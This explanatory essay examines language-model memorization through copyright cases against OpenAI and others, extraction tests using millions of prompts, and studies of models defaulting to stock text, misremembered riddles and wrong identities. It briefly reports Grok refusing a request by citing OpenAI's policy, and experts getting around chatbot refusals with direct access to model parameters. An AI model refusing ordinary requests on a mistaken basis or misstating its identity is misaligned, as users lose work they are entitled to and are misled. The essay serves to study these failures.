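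The publishers' own test for copying has a similar limit. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the New York Times and the Daily News group want an immediate ruling on articles that meet two conditions. At least 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. The publishers remove quotations before comparing the texts.

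A 400-word article contains 398 three-word sequences, and changing one word alters up to three of them. The copy could therefore differ in 26 scattered words and still pass the test, as long as one run of 16 words stayed unchanged. The test is a sensible way to find edited copies, but a reprint on another site would pass as easily as the publisher's page.

A newspaper that prints an agency's story usually doesn't own the copyright in it, so a match with the newspaper's page may support the agency's claim rather than the newspaper's. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles in the case, but it doesn't report whether agency copy is the reason.

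### The New York Times exhibits

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint gave 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of Times articles, sometimes with only a few words changed. Each prompt was the opening of an article, so the method was in effect the prefix test that memorization researchers use.

OpenAI replied in a January 2024 blog post that such output was "a rare bug" and that the articles appeared to be years old and to have spread across many third-party websites. If they had, that would explain why the model memorized them so well, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI had permission to use them. It would also make the exhibit weak evidence of how well the model memorized a typical Times article, which has fewer copies. The Times had no reason to choose typical articles, since it needed only to show that the copying happened.

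In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI also accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force the model to recite. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI asked the court to make the publishers hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit. That request was reasonable, because without a record of the failed attempts, nobody can tell whether a passage appeared on the first try or the thousandth. But a long match is still strong evidence of memorization even after many tries, because a model that hadn't memorized the article would be very unlikely to produce several hundred words of it.

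In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the publishers' main claims to proceed. He found that the exhibits, together with widely publicized cases, made infringement by ChatGPT's users plausible, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The publishers needed only a plausible claim at that stage, so the ruling did not decide how often ChatGPT recites articles.

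### Twenty-four matches in 20 million chats

Both sides have since measured how often it happens. In September 2026 each asked the judge to rule on central questions without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news cases gives the results of several tests. This document is separate from OpenAI's brief against the authors. OpenAI repeated the first result in another brief in October.

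| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles | 24 verbatim matches, or 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert entered prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | No matches in over 68,000 outputs |
| OpenAI's expert tried to force out 19 randomly chosen articles, with over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the articles' content on average |
| Experts for three groups of publishers tried to force out articles, with over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

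The publishers' experts also searched real conversations and found matches at rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent. The two longest matches OpenAI mentions from these searches are 29 and 43 words long.

Passages this short are hard to interpret. Twenty-nine words is usually fewer than 50 tokens, the minimum in most memorization research, and a match of that length could be a quotation that many outlets printed. Some of the 24 matches may therefore not be memorized Times text. But a search for verbatim matches also misses articles that the model reproduces with a few words changed.

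The publishers' main answer is that the court should bar OpenAI from using the sample, as a penalty for destroying evidence. In a joint filing in July 2026, they say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and deleted or replaced 10 percent of the 20 million chosen for the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also ask the court to treat as established that the full logs contained substantial copying. OpenAI answered in August that these were routine practices in a large case and that the publishers had mischaracterized events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

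The replacements alone probably couldn't have changed the overall match rate much. At the measured rate, the 2 million missing conversations would have contained two or three matches. If they had contained matches 100 times as often, the total for the sample would have been about 260, or 0.0013 percent. The publishers' stronger complaint concerns conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages. They say the replacements left too few of these in the sample, which is their main source of evidence on copying from those pages. But copying text from a web page that ChatGPT has just read is not evidence of memorization.

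The output filter may also have distorted the evidence by blocking recited articles before users saw them. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it introduced the filter, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land reports that the two sides' experts initially identified 68 alleged recitals in these and the original 20 million conversations, 108 million in total, which is a lower rate than in the 20 million alone. The experts may have counted differently, but the lower rate doesn't suggest that the filter was hiding many recitals in ordinary use.

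The judge has not yet decided between these accounts. PPC Land notes that the publishers are holding back their claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's output until the court rules on the request for penalties. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the judge had not yet ruled on fair use, and OpenAI's list of court filings showed no such ruling in late November.

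### A rate over chats and a test on one article

OpenAI's 24 matches and the Times's exhibits don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. The rate over all chats depends on what people ask for as well as on what the model has memorized:

$$r = q \times p$$

Here $q$ is the share of chats in which a user's request might lead the model to recite one of the articles, and $p$ is the share of those chats in which it does. The measured rate over all chats, $r$, is 24 in 20 million. Most people use ChatGPT for things like homework, recipes and code, so $q$ must be small, but neither side has published an estimate. The measured $r$ is consistent with a $p$ of 12 percent if $q$ is one in 100,000, or 0.12 percent if $q$ is one in 1,000.

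A test on one article makes the request every time, so its result doesn't depend on $q$. It measures whether the model can produce that article, which is more useful to the article's owner. Using later articles from the same newspaper as a matched comparison can also rule out lucky guesses. But the test doesn't show whether any reader has ever received the article that way.

Each measurement therefore suits a different part of the legal argument. The rate over chats is relevant to market harm, since a newspaper loses few subscribers to text that almost nobody sees. But even a tiny rate can produce many copies. The publishers say OpenAI's archive holds tens of billions of conversations, and at the measured rate, every 10 billion would contain about 12,000 matches.

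The forced tests are more relevant to whether a model can reproduce a given work, but their averages don't show the results for the articles with the most copies. If a model reproduced one article in 50 in full and 2.4 percent of each of the others, the average would still be under 4.4 percent. OpenAI compares the average from these tests with the 16 percent of a book that plaintiffs' experts recovered in the Google Books case, where an appeals court found fair use. The comparison would be more informative if OpenAI also gave the figure for the most fully reproduced articles.

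Even a small percentage of this archive can be many articles. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6 percent of those would be about 157,000. The publishers want damages for each article rather than for each newspaper issue, so the number of affected articles could matter a great deal.

Random samples are also a poor way to look for the effects of repetition. Two-thirds of the Times articles in the case date from before 1981, and most of those probably have few copies online. If 2.6 percent of the articles can be partly extracted, a random sample of 19 has a 61 percent chance of including none of those. OpenAI's sample of 710 should have included up to about 18. That test found no matches, which suggests that ordinary questions don't make the model reproduce such articles, but not that the model hasn't memorized them. A better sample would group articles by number of copies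 and test some from each group, as Carlini and colleagues did with the Pile.

### A news agency's case in Delhi

Syndication matters even more in the case that the Indian news agency ANI brought against OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. ANI sells its reports to other outlets, which publish them on their own sites. OpenAI had told ANI that the agency's website was on an internal blocklist. Blocking that site would stop OpenAI from collecting ANI's own pages but not its subscribers' copies. For a widely printed report, those copies could account for nearly all of a model's exposures to the text.

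Examples of ChatGPT repeating ANI's reports cannot by themselves show that the model memorized them. ChatGPT can search the web, so it may be copying from a subscriber's page it has just opened. An agency report may also consist largely of an official's statement that rival reporters quoted too. To show memorization, ANI would need examples produced with web search turned off, from reports published before the model's training ended. It would also need to compare these results with those for later ANI reports on similar subjects.

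The examples could still be useful in court. If ChatGPT displays a protected report without permission, ANI may have a claim whether the words came from the model's parameters or from a web page. But the remedy would differ, because OpenAI could prevent copying from web pages by changing the search tool, but that wouldn't remove memorized text from the model.

The court made an interim order in July 2026, and an appeal followed. An interim order governs the parties until trial, so it can't settle the questions the court set out at the start of the case: whether storing ANI's reports for training infringes copyright, whether using them to generate answers does, whether India's fair dealing exceptions apply, and whether an Indian court can hear the case when OpenAI's servers are abroad.

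### Whether the model itself is a copy

A court in Munich has gone further and treated memorized text inside a model as a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of well-known German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT contained the lyrics and that reproducing them in its answers infringed copyright.

Lyrics are well suited to this kind of claim because they are short, their wording rarely changes, and many websites carry the same song, so a model probably trains on a popular lyric many times. The requests in the case were also simple, so OpenAI couldn't attribute the results to elaborate prompts. The evidence was therefore much stronger than it would be for a typical news report. The judgment came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal when issued, so it did not settle the question for Germany.

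In the same month, an English court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator. It held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images. The difference matters because distributing a model that counts as a copy might infringe copyright, even if the model never displays the work to a user.

The US Copyright Act doesn't specify whether a model's parameters are a copy of a text that the model may or may not produce. American courts had not ruled on this question when Lemley and Cooper (2026) examined it in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. Some had rejected the broader argument that a model is automatically a derivative work (a new work based on an existing one) of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a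 work only if someone can extract that work in a straightforward way. They think this is the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the relevant cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

This test would exclude much of what researchers count as memorized. For example, most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* was unlikely to appear even within 100,000 tries, which few people would call straightforward. Courts would have to decide where to draw the line between a song that appears on request, which clearly passes, and a passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear, which clearly fails.

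Courts would also have to decide whose attempts to extract text count. A chatbot may refuse a request that succeeds on the underlying model. If the test is what an ordinary user can extract, that refusal could keep the model from counting as a copy, even though its parameters are unchanged. The refusal is irrelevant if the test is what an expert with access to the parameters can extract. This choice matters most for developers who publish their models, because they can't control the prompts or add a filter that users can't remove.

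Repetition would strongly affect whether a model counts as containing a copy under the functional test, because repeated text is easier to extract. A model might contain a copy of a famous song but not of an obscure one, even if its developer collected both in the same way.

### Popular books and obscure ones

Andres Guadamuz, the copyright scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, believes that models retain only text that is heavily repeated in their training data. If he is right, most authors have little reason to fear that a model will reproduce their work verbatim, and showing that a model can reproduce a famous book proves little about an ordinary one.

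Measurements of books mostly fit this view. In a study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest open models they tested had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel and *1984*. For passages making up about 42 percent of the *Harry Potter* novel, there was at least an even chance of the model reproducing them from the text just before them.

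Models probably memorize famous books more than little-known thrillers because fans, reviewers, students and pirate sites all copy from the famous ones, so their sentences appear far more often in training data. The study measured memorization but not copy counts, so popularity is only a rough substitute for them. A stricter test would count exact and near copies of each passage in a public corpus and check whether the memorized passages of a book are the ones people quote most. When a model memorizes nearly a whole novel, full copies of the book are probably a bigger cause than quotations.

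The word "only" makes Guadamuz's claim too strong. Models memorize a few passages after seeing very few copies, and larger models need fewer copies than smaller ones. The amount memorized also differs between models trained on similar data. Popularity is therefore a good guide to which works a copyright owner should test first, but a developer can't cite a book's obscurity as proof that its model hasn't memorized it.

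*Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers have also recovered nearly complete books from some commercial chatbots, whose parameters are not public. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models keep only general patterns of language. They are compatible with the very low rates in the chat logs, because hardly any users try to extract a whole book.

OpenAI's figures in the authors' case show a similar contrast. Its expert found 14 matches with the authors' books in the 20 million conversations, and all but two were 32 words or shorter. The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts to try to extract passages, and the longest was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62 percent of the book, but it is longer than most newspaper articles, so measuring a passage as a percentage of the work can make a long one look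 unimportant.

### Stock clauses and licences

The text that models reproduce most reliably often has the weakest copyright protection. US copyright covers original expression, but not facts, ideas or short phrases. If there are only a few sensible ways to express an idea, courts may refuse to protect the wording, because otherwise the first person to write it down would control the idea. Copyright therefore usually won't protect a delivery notice or a one-line copyright statement.

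Copyright in longer stock clauses is less certain. In *Donald v. Zack Meyer's T.V. Sales* (1970), a US appeals court refused to protect a standard paragraph printed on invoices because it was little more than a rewording of earlier forms. In *Continental Casualty v. Beardsley* (1958), another appeals court accepted that insurance forms could be copyrighted, but protected them so narrowly that a competitor could use much of the same language. A contract clause reused from deal to deal probably has little original wording for anyone to claim. The drafter of a newly written agreement has a stronger claim, but fewer copies of the agreement exist, so a model is less likely to reproduce it verbatim.

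Newspapers also publish a lot of material with thin copyright protection. OpenAI's examples from the articles in the case include sports results from 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of snowfall totals in Colorado. The selection or layout of such a list might be original, but the facts are not. Any estimate of infringement based on recited passages should therefore count lists and stock paragraphs separately from reporting.

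Software licences are different because their text may well be original enough for copyright protection. The Free Software Foundation allows exact copies of its licence but not altered ones, so misquoting the licence could be more of a copyright problem than reproducing it exactly.

The more serious legal problem is that a model can recite code without its authorship notice, as GPT-2 did. A programmer who used the code might then unknowingly break a licence that requires the notice, such as the MIT License.

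The news publishers make a similar complaint about bylines and copyright notices, which they say OpenAI removed while turning web pages into training text. US law forbids anyone to remove such information intentionally if they have reason to know that this will enable or conceal infringement. OpenAI replies that its programs were designed to keep readable text, and that any loss of notices was a side effect. It also cites a ruling in a case against Meta, in which the judge reasoned that a company whose copying is fair use shouldn't be liable for having "removed some boilerplate" in the process.

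OpenAI adds that readers would seldom be misled. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's expert judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 alleged recitals. This may be true when the user asked for a Times article by name. It is less likely when the text appears in an answer about something else, where a missing credit would do the most harm.

Deduplication can add to the problem by removing credit lines that many articles share. Recording each document's source separately would help a developer trace recited articles, even if the training text omits those lines.

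Reciting boilerplate is poor evidence that a model has memorized anything else. A model that can recite a licence with 30,000 copies is hardly more likely to recite a news report with six. A phrase that only one newspaper prints, like those in the Dutch news study, is more useful, because a model's ability to complete it supports a claim that the developer copied that newspaper's pages for training. To show that the model can reproduce a particular article, the newspaper still has to test the model on that article.

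## Stock text as a model's default output

Language models may produce some repeated text without being asked for it, although plaintiffs' experts needed millions of prompts to extract parts of news articles from OpenAI's models. When a prompt contains little information, the output depends mostly on what was common in training. The most probable continuation of a prompt that resembles the opening of a much-repeated passage can be the rest of that passage, even if the user wants something else.

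Suppose the opening of a saying leads to its usual ending 999 times in a corpus for every time it leads to a different one. The odds of the usual ending are then 999 to 1. An instruction to end the saying differently lowers those odds by some factor $k$:

$$\text{odds with the instruction} = \frac{\text{odds without the instruction}}{k}$$

The different ending becomes the more probable one only if $k$ is above 999. Extra copies of the saying raise this threshold, while training a model to follow instructions should raise $k$.

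There is less evidence for this effect than for extraction. Researchers have measured how often models fall back on famous phrases and riddles, and how often chatbots give another company's name as their own. For wrong contact details, the evidence is mostly individual cases that someone noticed. For licence headers with the wrong owner and contract clauses that assume the wrong country's law, the effect is conjecture.

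### Output without a topic

Memorized passages made up only a small part of the text that Lee and colleagues' model, trained on C4, generated without a prompt. Most of these passages seemed to come from advertisements. One, which invited customers to ring a phone number, had 5,497 copies in C4, and another, for holiday lodges, had 571. A third, for a pressure-washing service in an Illinois town, appears only once in that exact form, though it reads like a template with the town filled in. The model had no later training as a chatbot, so these adverts must have come from the corpus. Lee and colleagues point out that a story-writing game such as AI Dungeon shouldn't produce adverts for real products.

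Newer models also have defaults, but it's harder to tell where they come from. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models prompts with no topic, such as "Actually," or punctuation alone. They left out the chat template, which normally marks where the user's message begins and ends.

Kwon and Zou measured clear differences between model families. Programming and mathematics made up just over half the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. Meta's Llama models wrote more literature, and the Chinese DeepSeek models wrote more about religion than the others did. Qwen, another Chinese family, often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects heavy use of exam data in training. These differences could arise without repeated passages in the training data, since a million different programming exercises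 could also make programming a default topic.

In 6.8 percent of the samples, the model got stuck repeating a phrase, and these samples are closer to stock text. Polite phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know" appeared in about 27 percent of the stuck samples from Qwen and GPT-OSS. A Llama model repeated a footer inviting readers to follow someone on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. Many of the links the models produced were invalid, but in one Llama sample the Facebook and Instagram links led to real personal accounts.

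The footer looks like web boilerplate, but the polite phrases are at least as likely to come from chat training. Comparing each model with its version from before chat training would help separate the two sources by showing which of Kwon and Zou's stock phrases were already present. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes such a comparison for vague prompts like "Think of a food", with 50 answers to each prompt from both versions.

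Chatbot users probably see little of this stock text. When Kwon and Zou added the usual chat template, the models often produced only a question about what the user wanted to discuss.

### Famous phrases with a different ending

Memo Trap is a harder test because the model must depart from a familiar text when told to. It was one of the winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy", then gives the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow". The model is correct if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". The task has 936 items of this kind, and random guessing would get half of them right.

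McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, found that most families of models did steadily worse as they grew. GPT-4 scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model. Google's PaLM models recovered somewhat at the largest size, according to *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022):

| PaLM parameters | Memo Trap accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 54.6% |
| 8 billion | 33.5% |
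| 62 billion | 31.0% |
| 540 billion | 40.2% |

Larger models memorize more, so you would expect the decline if memorized phrases cause the errors. But the contest didn't count copies of each phrase, so the link to repetition is an inference. The scoring is also slightly unfair, because it would mark "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy" wrong at "fonder" even though the sentence follows the instruction.

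Training models to follow instructions didn't reliably help. In another winning task, Resisting Correction, the prompt tells the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including mistakes such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the mistakes more often, although performance recovered somewhat in the largest models of several families. Performance fell more with size in two families that had received further training to make them more useful to people.

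*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports results on both tasks for three reasoning models. With longer reasoning, all three improved on Resisting Correction, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also improved on Memo Trap. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap once it used extended reasoning, then levelled off. These trends don't show how much of GPT-4's problem remains.

### Familiar puzzles with the trick removed

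The most recent measurements come from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the answer is that Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both sets, and 100 people each answered a few riddles from both.

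| | Correct on original riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91 percent of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from giving a trick answer to a plain question. These errors could come from a general tendency to treat riddles as tricks rather than from recall of particular riddles. The altered cowboy riddle still ends with the question of how this is possible, which suggests a trick even when there isn't one.

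Fascendini and colleagues tested recall by giving models the first 40 percent of each original riddle, and models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is the best evidence that memorized text itself interferes with solving altered riddles, although the most widely copied riddles may also be the most obviously riddle-like.

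Two earlier studies support the same explanation. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes famous puzzles that researchers had altered to make the answers trivial. Every model did better when the researchers moved the same problem into a new setting, so the familiar wording was causing some of the errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports tests of eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

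Fascendini and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning might have helped, but it can also make things worse. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle, changed so that the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual growth.

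Similarly, when *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, models sometimes still gave the original answer. One model worked out the correct new answer, −1, then changed it to the original answer, 20, on the grounds that a number of feet can't be negative. Models made this kind of error more often on older problem collections, which have had longer to spread online. Older collections also differ from newer ones in style and difficulty, so this is only weak evidence that online copies cause the error.

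### Chatbots that give another company's name

Stock text can also affect a model's answer to "Who are you?" Unless the developer trains the model on the right answer or puts it in the prompt, the most probable answer is the one chatbots give most often in the training corpus. Many such answers written since ChatGPT's release name OpenAI.

The best-known case is from 2023, when Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request by citing OpenAI's use case policy, as The Hindu reported. The Daily Dot reported that Grok also gave OpenAI's support address to users who wanted to report a problem. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally trained Grok on some of it.

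The main rival explanation is distillation, deliberately training a model on another model's answers. According to a short post, *Elon Musk Testifies xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Model Outputs*, Musk confirmed in testimony that xAI did this. If xAI did so before the 2023 release, distillation would explain Grok's replies at least as well as accidental copying from the web.

DeepSeek has given an explanation similar to Babuschkin's. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained its V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers also denied that its R1 model had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Accidental copying is plausible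 because web pages contain a lot of chatbot text, though companies accused of distillation have an incentive to blame the web.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found this kind of identity confusion in 7 of 27 models. The confused models wrote differently from the models they claimed to be, so the researchers concluded that these were not renamed copies and mainly blamed fine-tuning that failed to teach a model its identity. But their comparison can't rule out distillation, because a model trained partly on another's answers could still write differently from it overall.

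In one collected case, Google's Gemini Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, when someone asked it in Chinese what it was. This fits well with the explanation that models learn such claims from web text. Chinese web pages probably contain more replies from Chinese chatbots than English pages do, which would explain why the language mattered.

Some models still often misidentified themselves in 2026. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models by hiding questions about their identity in stories, unrelated tasks and images. MiniMax-M2.5 gave a wrong identity in the first person in 82 percent of conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. Krishna and Jain designed these prompts to draw out mistakes, so ordinary users should see far fewer.

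The rate fell from 61 to 11 percent between successive versions of Kimi, and from 74 to 14 percent between successive versions of Qwen. Chatbot replies were still on the web, so better training on identity is a likely reason for the drop, as Krishna and Jain suggest, though the companies may also have filtered their data better. Even if repeated web text supplies the wrong name, later training can largely keep it from reaching users.

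### Contact details, licence owners and governing law

Grok's wrong support address is also a real example of stock contact details. An address at the end of a standard reply is likely to appear in many copies of that reply, so a model can learn the two together. The phone number in Lee and colleagues' advert and the links in Llama's footer show that models also produce contact details without being asked a question. If a user requests a customer notice without supplying a phone number, a model might therefore fill in someone else's real number. But a made-up number can also belong to someone by chance, so a working number isn't proof of memorization.

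A licence header has a similar gap where the owner's name goes. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 copies of a header, of which 20,000 name one large company and the other 80,000 each name a different person. The company's name is by far the most probable, although four out of five headers name someone else. A programmer who asks for the header without giving a name could get the company's name every time under greedy decoding.

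This is conjecture, and the problem may be rare in practice. Many published headers have a placeholder instead of a name, and chat training may teach a model to use one. If a wrong name appears, it is worth checking the project's other files first, because a coding assistant may have copied the name from one of them rather than from its training data.

The effect on contracts is also conjecture. Someone in Kenya who asks a model for a consultancy agreement might get a clause that applies the law of an American state. Lee and colleagues warn that common ways of collecting and cleaning web text can over-represent English speakers who publish on established sites, so this default is plausible.

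Repeated wording may not be why a model defaults to American law when it drafts a contract. Training on thousands of American contracts could produce the same default even if no clause appeared twice. The people who write examples for chat training may also be mostly American, which could have the same effect. If the model is copying, its clause should match a widely used form word for word, and should still match when the user rephrases the request.

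### Changing one element of a template

A user can check whether a model preserves a change made to familiar text. Resisting Correction is a good basis for this check because it compares the model's output with the wording the user supplied.

1. Take a standard notice and change one element that nearly all copies share, such as "within 30 days" to "within 19 days". Choose a sensible change rather than a spelling mistake, which a model might correct for good reason.
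2. Ask the model to make a routine edit, such as filling in a name and address, and to leave all the other wording unchanged.
3. Compare the two versions with a program that marks differences. A person who knows the usual wording can easily read "30" where the text has "19".
4. Do the same with a newly written notice of about the same length that also has a 19-day limit.

If the model restores "30 days" in the standard notice but keeps "19 days" in the new one, the familiar wording is the likely cause. If it changes both, it may treat 30 days as the normal limit or make errors with numbers in general.

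One successful edit doesn't show that a model will reliably keep the new wording. If a model restores the old wording 5 percent of the time, it takes 59 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. Someone who plans to process thousands of notices should run 59 tries first and repeat the check after switching to a new version of the model.
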